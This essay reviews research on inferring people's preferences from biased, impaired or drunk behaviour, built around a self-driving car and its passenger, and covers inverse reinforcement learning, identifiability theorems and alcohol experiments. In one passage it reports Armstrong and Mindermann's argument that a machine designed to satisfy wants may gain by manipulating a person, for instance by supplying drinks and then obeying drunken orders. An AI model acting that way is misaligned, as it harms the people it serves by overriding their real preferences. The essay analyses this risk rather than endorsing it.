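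Biased behaviour could reveal more about preferences than rational behaviour when the program modelled the bias correctly. This happened for at least one setting of every bias except loss aversion. For example, a passenger who never errs and prefers home to the bar always asks for home, whether the gap between them is 1 or 4. A passenger with $\beta = 1$ asks for the bar 27% of the time if the gap is 1 and 2% of the time if it is 4, so the errors show how strong the preference is.

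The same thing happened with simulated drivers. Those who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much they cared about speed. Those who planned only three steps ahead also merged, except when they cared a lot about speed and left the road to overtake. The program had to infer which of four possible settings matched a driver's preferences. It typically gave the true setting a probability of 0.25 when the driver was far-sighted, which is no better than guessing. The probability reached about 0.5 when the driver was short-sighted.

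Chan and colleagues simulated people because experimenters can't assign a bias to a real person, or look up that person's true reward function to check what they inferred. Asking people what they want would not solve this, since the experimenters would need a theory of the biases in the replies. The results therefore measure how much a good model of bias would help a designer who already had one, and learning that model from the same behaviour would require further assumptions.

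### False beliefs and failed plans

Some people choose sensibly but are wrong about the facts, like the passenger who asks for a house the family sold years ago. To allow for false beliefs, *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) proposes first watching people on tasks where the goal is known. The program looks for a set of beliefs under which their actions would have been nearly right, then uses those beliefs to interpret what they do when the goal is unknown. In one test, twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and the beliefs that best explained their play described a slower game than the real one.

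The software then calculated what each key press would have done in the game the player seemed to imagine, and chose the action whose effect in the real game was closest. With this help, players crashed significantly less and succeeded significantly more. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7. These results are only indirect evidence that the software had correctly inferred the players' beliefs. The craft also moved 30% more slowly with help, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes.

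Knowing the goals at the start matters a great deal. In a simulation, a rival method that estimated wants and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than Reddy and colleagues' method. If the program watches only one task, it can explain anything a player does by supposing that the player thinks every button leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues also assume that the false beliefs stay the same, which they consider reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine but still finds it unintuitive.

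A related method from neuroscience does estimate wants and beliefs together. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that moved between two food boxes, using coloured lights as hints about whether they contained food. The animal overestimated how often food appeared and disappeared. The program was not given these mistaken assumptions or how much the animal disliked walking and pressing a button, but it recovered both. The assumptions stayed fixed, although the animal's guess about which box held food changed from moment to moment. The test was favourable because the simulated animal made decisions in the way the program assumed.

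People also fail because they stop thinking too soon. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled a person who searches ahead for a limited and randomly varying time, acts on the partial plan and then plans again. They tested the model in a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three gems. In one run, the walker uses a key on the first door towards the blue gem without noticing that reaching it takes two other keys. The blue gem is now out of reach, but the model still correctly infers that the walker wanted it.

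Changes of direction also help the model infer the walker's goal. In another run the walker sets off, realises that a second key is necessary and turns back for it. The Boltzmann model treats backtracking as fairly ordinary noise, so it still favoured the wrong gem after the walker turned round. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the walker's goal at intervals along ten such paths. Their model's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. This was a small pilot, but their model also did fairly well on mazes that five real people had walked, identifying the right gem 79% of the time when three-quarters of the path was complete.

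A car could use the same idea when a passenger on the way to the pharmacy suddenly asks to go home. If the passenger has left a prescription on the kitchen table, the request is evidence that they want to fetch it and still go to the pharmacy.

### Limited attention

People can also choose badly because they haven't noticed what matters. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) describe a way to infer biases in people's attention from their actions. They tested it on simulated drivers in real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo.

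Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies what happens when attention varies between comparisons. If $q$ is the probability that someone picks the first of two options, Xing's model is

$$\log \frac{q}{1-q} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the person would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much of that difference gets through, and $\eta$ is a pull towards one option for other reasons, such as its place on the screen. A 50–50 split can mean that the options are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to see.

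When people notice some differences between options more easily than others, a ranking inferred from their choices can be wrong. For example, a car's screen might offer passengers two of three routes at a time. If they thought carefully, they would value route A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. The advantages of A are hard to see on a small map, so only 60% choose it over B and 60% over C. The advantage of B over C is obvious, so 88% choose B. The majority picks the better route in every pair, but the standard method gives each route a single score based on all the choices. Because B beats C by a much larger majority than A does, the scores that fit best rank B above A.

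More votes would not correct the ranking. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate value, attention and default pulls, because any set of values could produce exactly the same choices, given the right pulls. Low attention also makes each choice less informative, so halving $\beta$ roughly quadruples the minimum number of choices needed to tell which of two options is better.

To look for this pattern in real data, Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. About 4.2% of the variation in the results was circular, meaning that no single set of scores could reproduce it. The figure expected from chance was 2.5%. The difference was statistically significant, but it shrank when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It could also come from pooling voters who want different things, so it is weak evidence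 for limited attention in particular.

Response times might help. In an older experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The time therefore gave some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice gave almost none. But judging angles is very different from judging destinations, and a passenger might answer slowly because the choice is hard or because they are tired.

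### Foresight that varies, and tastes still forming

Most of these models give a person one level of foresight. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets foresight change with the situation. The program learns a single reward function and several ways of acting on it, each adding up rewards over a different number of steps. It then learns how to mix them in each situation, for example when a car is close.

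The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The program predicted a person's next action correctly 64.7% of the time on the road and 71.8% on the highway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard IRL method. A version that could change foresight only between attempts reached 61.7% and 67.5%. Letting foresight vary within an attempt therefore seems to help, though it accounts for less than half of the improvement over the standard method.

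Two other results matter more for preference inference. Simple imitation, which learns no reward function, predicted actions better still, at 68.9% and 79.4%. The new method also inferred rewards close to those from the standard method, with average correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86, not far below the agreement between repeated runs of a single method. In these two tasks, a better model of planning improved predictions of people's actions without greatly changing the estimate of what they wanted.

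Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire answers. More anxious people varied their foresight less on the road task, but this link was no longer significant after allowing for how well people scored. On the highway, more impulsive people changed their foresight more when they were close to the vehicle ahead. That measure differed a lot between training runs, so a car could not yet use it to learn much about an individual passenger.

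A person may also not yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before finding that they enjoy thrillers most. A recommendation system that counted every early choice as a considered preference would infer the wrong tastes. The paper is a theoretical study of what an observer could learn from such a person.

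In one model, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the person by guessing that the latest choice is the favourite. But they prove that no method can reliably learn more than the favourite. For example, someone who always picks thrillers might love them and hate everything else, or might like all films equally, and the observer would see the same choices in both cases.

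Their other model assumes a Boltzmann chooser whose estimates of their own tastes gradually become accurate. This chooser still picks second-best films now and then, and the observer can work out the strength of each preference from how often they pick each kind. If the chooser learns fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. Whether an observer can also match the chooser's pattern of choices efficiently is still a conjecture. Both models fit someone trying out restaurants in a new city, but not a passenger whose judgement gets worse as the evening goes on.

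### Impairments that come and go

Nearly all of this work deals with mild, lasting biases. The passenger's four mornings were good evidence because the passenger was equally impatient on each. Someone who is always optimistic, or has a settled misconception about how a machine works, can be modelled the same way. Intoxication, delirium and panic are different because they start and stop, sometimes within a single ride.

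An estimate that averages over such changes is wrong all the time. Suppose a passenger is clear-headed on half of their rides, with $\beta = 1$, and has $\beta = 0.1$ on the rest. If two destinations differ in value by 2, the passenger asks for the one they want 88% of the time when clear-headed and 55% of the time otherwise, or about 72% overall. A car that fits a single $\beta$ to this record gets 0.46, so each request multiplies the odds that the passenger wants that destination by 2.5. The right factor is 7.4 when the passenger is clear-headed and 1.22 otherwise, so the car would give too little weight to clear-headed requests and too much to the others.

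A model of acute impairment would need a hidden state $z_t$ that can change over time, such as "usual" or "impaired":

$$P(a_{1:T} \mid r) = \sum_{z_{1:T}} \prod_{t} P(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\; P(a_t \mid r, \beta_{z_t}, b_{z_t}, h_{z_t})$$

Reliability $\beta$, beliefs $b$ and planning depth $h$ depend on the current state, while the wants $r$ stay the same. The sum covers every possible history of states. If the car infers that the passenger became impaired at eleven o'clock, it still gives full weight to earlier orders.

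Parts of such a model already exist. Wu and colleagues simulate an animal whose beliefs change from moment to moment. Kim and colleagues vary planning depth, but according to the traffic, not the person's condition. Horter and colleagues vary $\beta$ from one judgement to the next. None of them combined the three or tested their method on people who were drunk, delirious or frightened.

Horter and colleagues' approach also shows why the missing part is difficult. Their program rates the answer a person chose, not the question, so someone who answers a tricky question correctly keeps their full weight. This works because the test questions have correct answers, unlike a choice of destination. Lowering $\beta$ whenever a passenger's request sounded drunken would mean deciding beforehand which requests to disbelieve. The car would need some evidence of the passenger's state besides the request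 itself.

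## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal impairment

Watching the passenger for longer would not supply that evidence. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that even a complete record of someone's behaviour is compatible with any account of what they want. They also argued that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest account, does not solve the problem.

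### Any wants fit any behaviour

The argument treats behaviour as the output of a planner, which here includes any impairments. If $R$ is the person's reward function and $p$ is their planner, then

$$p(R) = \pi$$

where $\pi$ describes what the person would do in every situation, drunk or sober. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows $\pi$ exactly, so more data can't help. The observer still has to work out both $p$ and $R$, which is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say which numbers they are.

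They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour regardless. If a passenger asks to be driven to a bar, an observer who assumes nothing about how the passenger chooses can't tell whether they want to go to the bar, home or the airport.

This matters when a machine has to act. A plan's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best plan would. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever plan a machine adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any plan and any reward function. If the largest possible regret for a car's plan is 100, then whatever the car does, its passenger might have wants under which the regret is at least 50. Those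 wants may be very implausible, but the passenger's behaviour does not rule them out.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates its planner and reward function. They describe three "degenerate" explanations that are simple but useless. Suppose a passenger asks to go home at ten, when sober, and to the bar at eleven, when drunk.

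| Explanation | What the passenger wants at eleven | How the passenger chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | To ask for the bar | Always does what they most want at that moment |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Gives the same orders whatever they want |
| Always wrong | To avoid asking for the bar | Always does what they least want at that moment |

All three explanations fit the record perfectly, and in each of them alcohol has no effect on how well the passenger chooses. Any explanation's planner must produce the behaviour when run on its reward function, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The program for each degenerate explanation consists of the behaviour plus a few lines of code, so it is close to the simplest possible.

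A friend would say that the passenger wants to go home and chooses well until they drink. A second explanation fits the same behaviour. It reverses the sign of every reward and adds an instruction for the planner to reverse it back, so the passenger wants the bar, reliably asks for the wrong place when sober, and gets it right only when drunk. The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry, because reversing the sign of both $\beta$ and the rewards leaves their product unchanged. Written as programs, the two explanations are almost the same length, but a car that adopted the second would take a sober passenger who asked for home to the bar.

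The theorem and the regret bound don't depend on any measure of simplicity, but the other results measure simplicity by program length, which depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the friend's explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results for any "reasonable" language, one in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, and they leave it to intuition how little is enough. They also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not help.

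They only conjecture that the friend's explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main argument is that a planner must contain a lot of detail about biases to match human judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of this effect for each kind of product, and similar detail for every other bias.

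Under the standard way of favouring simplicity, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. If the friend's explanation were the simplest, the few lines of code that a degenerate explanation adds could be enough to rule it out. But the conjecture implies that degenerate explanations are simpler than the friend's, so the same rule would favour them instead.

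*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) disputes the related claim that human values are irreducibly complex. Someone who knows that Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes a vaccine would help can infer that she wants the vaccine. Such inferences reduce the number of wants that must be learned separately, but they assume that people choose suitable means to their ends, which is in doubt when a passenger is drunk.

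### Learning the planner from data

Behaviour combined with a little extra knowledge might be enough to infer what someone wants. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using twelve kinds of simulated walker. Six made no random errors: an optimal walker, two hyperbolic discounters, and one walker each that was short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. The other six used the same planners with Boltzmann noise added. All twelve walked on random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty.

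A neural network learned from 8,000 demonstrations how a walker turned a map and a set of rewards into moves. To infer unknown rewards, the program adjusted its estimate of them until the network's moves matched the walker's. The method assumed that a walker plans the same way on similar maps. One version was also given the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations. A second version, which had no true rewards to learn from, assumed that walkers were nearly optimal and started from a network that already imitated an optimal walker.

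Shah and colleagues then measured how much reward someone would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The ranges in the table cover two ways of training the network.

| Method | Average over twelve walkers | Optimal walker only |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 90% | 87% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 85–86% | 86–89% |
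| Learned planner, neither aid | −4 to 3% | −4 to 3% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann walker | 80% | 74% |
| Network that assumes an optimal walker | 67% | 87% |
| Exact calculation that assumes a near-optimal walker | 72% | 98% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one when both methods used a neural network. But for the optimal walker, an exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward. Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. Their detailed results support this for the six walkers without random errors, where the exact calculation always did best. A drunk passenger probably resembles the noisy walkers more, and the exact calculation did much worse on most of those, scoring about 9% on the one with Boltzmann noise and no other bias.

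The version with neither aid illustrates the theorem. It learned almost nothing about what the walkers wanted, yet it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal walker's moves on new maps, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. A car's accurate predictions of what a passenger will ask for are therefore poor evidence that it has correctly inferred what the passenger wants.

None of the extra assumptions fits a drunk passenger well. A drunk passenger may be far from optimal, and does not plan the way they do when sober. Using known rewards would require a set of drunken rides for which the car had already been given the passenger's intended destination.

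### Which modelling errors do little harm

A car's model of its passenger does not have to be right in every respect. Skalse and Abate worked out which wrong assumptions about a person's behaviour still let a method infer suitable rewards from unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires only that the inferred rewards imply the same best actions as the person's true rewards in every situation. The Boltzmann model meets this standard for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, even if their mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. The stricter standard requires the inferred rewards to rank every possible course of action correctly, and under it the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about $\beta$. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no wrong assumptions under either standard.

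This helps when alcohol only makes a passenger erratic. If they want to go home and still ask for home 55% of the time, a car that assumes the wrong $\beta$ will eventually learn that home is the better destination. But the stricter guarantee requires $\beta$ to stay the same throughout the record. If it falls when the passenger drinks, the car might still misjudge how much getting home matters compared with other things. Neither guarantee applies if the passenger still wants to go home but alcohol makes them ask for the bar more than half the time. The car can't detect this from the requests, because they show only how often the passenger asks for each destination.

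The standard models also fail if they are wrong about what outcomes a person expects from their actions, as with the passenger who has dementia, or about how steeply the person discounts the future. In these results, failure means any mismatch between the inferred and the true best actions. Skalse and Abate expect small errors to do limited damage, but they did not analyse this.

### Inferring beliefs and wants together

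Economists have found a similar limit. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns (rewards, beliefs about what each action leads to, and a discount factor) and compare them with the number of choice probabilities an observer can measure. For a person with two possible actions in each of ten situations, their formula gives 211 unknowns and ten measurable probabilities. Closing a gap this large requires strong assumptions.

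Knowing a person's goal in advance removes much of the ambiguity about why they chose badly. A tennis player who is serving wants to win the game, so Axel Anderson and colleagues could estimate what professional players believed about where to aim. Rawat and Rust report that Anderson and colleagues traced the players' less-than-optimal serving to distorted beliefs. A car rarely has such certain information about its passenger's goal. Rawat and Rust also note relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether they choose badly because they can't optimise or because their beliefs are wrong.

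Standard methods can also represent an impairment as a preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that a Boltzmann chooser with suitable rewards could produce any behaviour that gives every action some probability. One suitable set of rewards is the logarithm of each action's probability. If a drunk passenger asks for home 55% of the time and for the bar 45%, these rewards are −0.60 and −0.80, and the passenger appears to prefer home slightly. Fixing the value of a reference action, such as doing nothing, narrows the possible reward functions to one. If the passenger is not a Boltzmann chooser, the method still returns a reward function, but it may not reflect what the passenger wants.

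Even a perfectly competent agent's behaviour would not reveal all of its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI agents that choose optimally and know the true effects of their actions in the setting where they trained. In one example, two different models of a disease fit everything an observer has seen of a medical AI. The models imply different treatments for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level, so the observer can't predict which treatment the AI would choose. In other cases, the observer can rule out some actions.

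### Comparing sober and drunk rides

The most natural remedy is for the car to learn from sober rides what the passenger wants, then use that to interpret the drunk rides. The hidden-state model of acute impairment works this way because it keeps the passenger's wants fixed.

Suppose a passenger asks to go home on 88% of sober rides and 55% of drunk ones, and to go to the bar on the rest. At least three explanations fit these numbers exactly. A negative $\beta$ means the passenger usually picks the worse option.

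| Explanation | Preference when sober | Preference when drunk | $\beta$ when sober | $\beta$ when drunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol makes choices erratic | Home, by 2 | Home, by 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Alcohol makes the passenger almost indifferent | Home, by 2 | Home, by 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mirror image of erratic choice | Bar, by 2 | Bar, by 2 | −1 | −0.1 |

A car should be reluctant to accept a drunken request for the bar if alcohol makes choices erratic, but accepting it does little harm if the passenger is almost indifferent. Every request is equally probable under all three explanations, so a car that starts by giving them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 will still have those probabilities after a thousand rides. The sober record seems to help only because most people have already ruled out the mirror image and assumed that alcohol does not change what the passenger wants.

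Armstrong and Mindermann describe a formal version of this problem in an appendix. They add a switch to every situation that affects only the person's behaviour. With the switch off, the person pursues their usual goal perfectly. With it on, they act as if they were pursuing another goal. The appendix is about manipulation, from misleading advertisements to drug injections, but the switch could equally represent alcohol. Of the explanations they consider, the data exclude only the one in which the person has the same wants and is fully rational in both states. These three remain:

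- The person's wants change, and they pursue the new ones rationally.
- Their wants stay the same, but their choices no longer serve them.
- Their wants change and their rationality fails, but by coincidence their choices suit the new wants.

Under the same appendix's definition, a machine overrides someone's preferences when it puts them in a situation where they choose badly by the standard of those preferences. A car that offered its passenger free drinks and then carried out the drunken orders could fit this definition. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine designed to satisfy people's wants may have an incentive to do this. Even if the machine gives a low probability to the new wants being genuine, they may be so easy to satisfy that creating them raises its expected score. The definition is very broad, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Because it leaves out self-determination,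 a machine that could make someone perfectly rational but doesn't would also count as overriding that person's preferences.

That a person wants the same things drunk and sober is a normative assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for an assumption about wants or planners that observations can't establish. It is often sensible, since someone who wants to get home safely rarely stops wanting it after four drinks. But a drunk passenger may ask the car to pull over at once because they are about to be sick. Their sober rides include no such request, so a car that relied only on those rides could dismiss it as an error.

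The designer has to decide which wants can be allowed to depend on being drunk, and can't work this out from the record of rides. A designer could reasonably say that the passenger has always wanted the car to stop whenever they feel sick, and that only the situation has changed. But the same reasoning would also allow "go to the bar whenever I am drunk" to count as a fixed want.

The remedy also assumes that sober choices are better. A passenger who is too shy to visit friends when sober might say they make better choices after a drink. Economists have proposed rules for discarding one of two conflicting choices, but such a rule is itself a normative assumption.

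### Where the extra assumptions could come from

People often judge that a friend is too drunk to mean what they say, and often agree with each other. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions. A designer could try to build these assumptions into a car by asking many people which choices look irrational.

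This assumes that people agree closely enough, but Armstrong and Mindermann's own evidence for their conjecture gives reason to doubt that. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

If the passenger says the next morning that they had really wanted to go home, that statement is also behaviour, and some planner would produce it whatever they had wanted. Using it as evidence assumes that the passenger remembers the evening, is honest about it and has the authority to speak for their drunk self. People's assessments of their own values can also change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

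Physiological evidence is useful because it does not depend on the request. A breath test can show that a passenger has drunk a lot, and clinical tests of decision-making capacity can provide another kind of outside evidence. But a breath test cannot show where the passenger wants to go. The car also needs a rule that connects the reading to a lower $\beta$ or a particular bias. Researchers who estimate that rule from drunk people's choices must assume something about what those people wanted.

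Examining how a person makes decisions could reveal more than their behaviour does. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with a very strong hand against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his betting. This works only if the observer knows what each part of the program represents, and with a brain the observer would have to work that out first.

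*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) assumes that everyone's judgements depend on all the genuine qualities of what they are judging, and that no bias is common to everyone. Under further technical conditions, a program can then separate the qualities from the biases. This would not work for a group of drunk people if alcohol biased all their judgements in the same way, because the program could treat the shared bias as a shared preference.

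Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) likewise argues that no amount of data about what people chose can determine what they ought to choose. The comparison fits only part of the passenger's case. What the passenger wants at eleven o'clock may be an ordinary fact about their mind, which better evidence could help to establish. But if alcohol has changed what they want, someone still has to decide whether their sober or drunk wishes should determine where the car goes, and no one could work that out from a breath test or a brain scan.

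## Intoxication and conflicting choices

Alcohol may make a passenger's choices more random, change what the passenger wants, or leave those wants unchanged but make the passenger notice only some of them. Experiments on drinkers give some evidence about which of these happens. Economists have proposed rules for the separate problem of deciding which of two conflicting choices should count.

### Noise, new wants or narrower attention

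Suppose the passenger values company at the bar at 3 and a late night before an early flight at −5. Going home is worth 0, so the bar is worth −2 overall. When sober, the passenger has a rationality parameter $\beta$ of 1 and asks for the bar 12% of the time. Alcohol could change this in different ways.

| Effect of alcohol | Value of the bar when choosing | Requests for the bar | Requests after a reminder of the flight |
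|---|---|---|---|
| None (sober) | −2 | 12% | 12% |
| Noisier choices ($\beta = 0.1$) | −2 | 45% | 45% |
| Tomorrow matters less (late night costs 1) | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Passenger notices only a fifth of the cost | 2 | 88% | 12% |

Noise alone can't push requests for the bar above 50% while $\beta$ is positive. The behaviour in the last two rows is the same until somebody mentions the flight. Strictly, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to the reply to a reminder, since that reply is still behaviour. But few people would insist that reminding someone of a flight they had already booked changed what they wanted.

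The psychologists Claude Steele and Robert Josephs named the narrowing of attention "alcohol myopia" in 1990. On their theory, a drinker attends mainly to whatever is most salient, which in a bar is usually the immediate fun rather than the next day's consequences. The theory also predicts that alcohol should make people more careful when the risk is most salient. Wagner, Sevincer and colleagues (2018) tested this by making the low chances of winning salient in gambling games. Drunk participants who were shown the low chances prominently took less risk than drunk or sober participants in a comparison group. Eye-tracking linked the effect to drunk participants' greater attention to the odds. In a field study with a slot machine, bar customers who had drunk more gambled less persistently when the low chances were salient.

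These results are hard to explain by noise, which should not make people more cautious when they can see the odds. They also don't fit the idea that alcohol simply makes people more willing to take risks.

### The generalised axiom of revealed preference

Economists usually look for noise by testing whether a person's choices are consistent with each other. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends Samuelson's weak axiom to chains of choices. If someone picks bundle $x^1$ at prices $p^1$ when they could have afforded $x^2$, they should not then pick $x^2$ at prices at which $x^1$ would have cost less:

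$$p^1 \cdot x^1 \ge p^1 \cdot x^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p^2 \cdot x^2 \le p^2 \cdot x^1$$

Here $p \cdot x$ is the cost of the bundle. The same must hold for longer chains, so someone who reveals a preference for A over B and B over C must not reveal a strict preference for C over A. Choices that satisfy the axiom could have come from a person maximising some fixed reward function.

Two orders are enough to break it. A customer has $10 to spend on sliders (small burgers) and dumplings, and the prices change between orders.

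| Order | Slider price | Dumpling price | What the customer buys | Cost of the other order's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 | $2 | 2 sliders, 4 dumplings | $8 |
| Second | $2 | $1 | 4 sliders, 2 dumplings | $8 |

In the first order, the customer could have had the second bundle plus two extra sliders, so they must have preferred the first bundle. In the second order, they could have had the first bundle plus two extra dumplings, so they must have preferred the second. No fixed ranking of the bundles fits both orders. Like a similar argument in *GARP for Kids*, this one relies on more food always being better, so it fails for a customer who is already full.

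A single mistake is enough to violate the axiom, so researchers also measure how serious the violations are. Afriat's index is the largest fraction by which they can multiply every budget to make the contradictions disappear. In this example the index is 0.8, so the customer may have wasted up to a fifth of the money. Researchers often count choices as acceptably consistent if the index is at least 0.95.

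Short tests are easy to pass by luck. Drichoutis and Nayga (2017), in *Economic rationality under cognitive load*, simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. With ten choices each, 66% scored at least 0.95. With 20 choices, 18% did, and with 60, only two people did.

In a long enough test, a large fall in $\beta$ would be obvious. Suppose a passenger chooses between each pair of three destinations, A, B and C, worth 4, 2 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the three choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, about 3% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, they do so 24% of the time, almost as often as if the passenger chose at random (25%).

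### Experiments with drinkers

In 2013 Daniel Burghart, Paul Glimcher and Stephanie Lazzaro published experiments from a bar on New York's Lower East Side. According to Nathan E. Science's *An economist walks into a bar* (2014), 317 customers chose between combinations of sliders and dumplings or between cash lotteries. Each customer took a breathalyser test. Those well above the US legal driving limit of 0.08% satisfied GARP about as often as sober customers. They also did about as well on the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two lotteries hold when the same third prize is mixed into both.

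Burghart and colleagues then looked at appetite for risk. Men's appetite for risk did not vary with blood alcohol. Women were more cautious than men at low levels but became less cautious as the level rose, and the study predicted that the two sexes would match at nearly twice the driving limit.

Customers in a bar choose how much to drink, so people with a blood alcohol level of 0.15% may differ in other ways from people at 0.02%. Practised drinkers may be less impaired at the same level, and someone too drunk to follow the instructions is unlikely to end up in the data. Randomly assigning how much people drink avoids most of these problems.

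Corazzini, Filippin and Vanin (2015), in *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol*, gave some students in Milan peach juice with ethanol and others juice that only smelled of alcohol. A separate group heard no mention of alcohol. In one task, students were offered €20 on a cash card and said how much extra money would persuade them to wait for it. In another, they received €20 and could donate some of it to Médecins Sans Frontières.

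| Group | Average blood alcohol | Extra to wait one day | Extra to wait eight days | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (20 people) | 0.06% | €7.48 | €13.10 | €4.65 |
| Placebo (19) | 0.00% | €4.34 | €9.74 | €7.18 |
| No mention of alcohol (38) | Not measured | €5.40 | €9.62 | €9.50 |

The drinkers were more impatient than the placebo group. The eight-day difference fell just short of statistical significance in a simple comparison ($p$ about 0.10), but Corazzini and colleagues report a strong effect once they account for how drunk each person was. If the effect is real, changed wants or narrowed attention explain it better than noise does, because noise would not push everyone in the same direction.

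Their result on risk conflicts with the one from New York. The drunk women became more cautious, giving up almost 30% of the expected winnings to avoid uncertainty, while the drunk men were slightly drawn to risk. The alcohol group included only eight women, and the link between blood alcohol and caution among women was only marginally significant. Neither finding is strong enough to justify having a car adjust for a passenger's sex.

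Corazzini and colleagues also argue that alcohol added no noise, because the drinkers' bids for a video game were less spread out than other people's. This is weak support, because the drinkers' answers about risk and about waiting one day were more spread out than those of either other group. The spread between people also does not measure how inconsistent any one person is.

In *The Effects of Alcohol Use on Economic Decision Making*, Bregu, Deck and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 82 people to drink tonic water or vodka and tonic, with a target blood alcohol level of 0.08% for the vodka group. The drinkers solved 56% of the maths and logic problems in ten seconds or less, within a percentage point of the sober group, and took risks about as often. Higher blood alcohol was associated with more cooperation and generosity, the reverse of the Milan result, but the two groups did not differ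 significantly on either measure. The association depends partly on differences among the drinkers, some of whom had not finished their vodka, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a difference between the randomly assigned groups would be.

In *Alcohol reduces aversion to ambiguity*, Tyszka, Macko and Stańczak (2015) let 100 bar customers choose which of two urns to draw from. One held 30 cards, 15 of which were vouchers for a free drink, and the other held an unknown number of vouchers for two free drinks. Customers with more alcohol in their blood chose the unknown urn more often, though the effect appeared only in men. The paper gives the boundaries between its blood-alcohol groups as 0.5% and 1%, but those levels would kill most people and its questionnaire used parts per thousand, so the boundaries must be 0.05% and 0.1%.

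Tyszka and colleagues think that men who drink act more on a cultural ideal of courage. But the unknown urn was also the one that offered two drinks, so people who had drunk a lot may have chosen it simply because they wanted more to drink.

Another experiment tested whether alcohol makes preferences circular by having the same people choose between lotteries both sober and after an intoxicating dose. Alcohol made little difference for most people, but it changed how a minority perceived or chose between lotteries that were nearly alike. The analysis separated stable preferences carried out with errors from preferences that themselves vary. Even a Boltzmann chooser with a very low $\beta$ has an orderly underlying ranking, so the experiment is evidence that alcohol leaves the ranking orderly, but much weaker evidence that it leaves $\beta$ unchanged.

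### What passing a consistency test proves

Choices can satisfy GARP without reflecting what a person wants. A customer who spends every dollar on dumplings, whatever the prices, satisfies it whether they love dumplings or are just choosing the nearest plate. A passenger who asks for the bar every time because its sign is the only thing in view is just as consistent.

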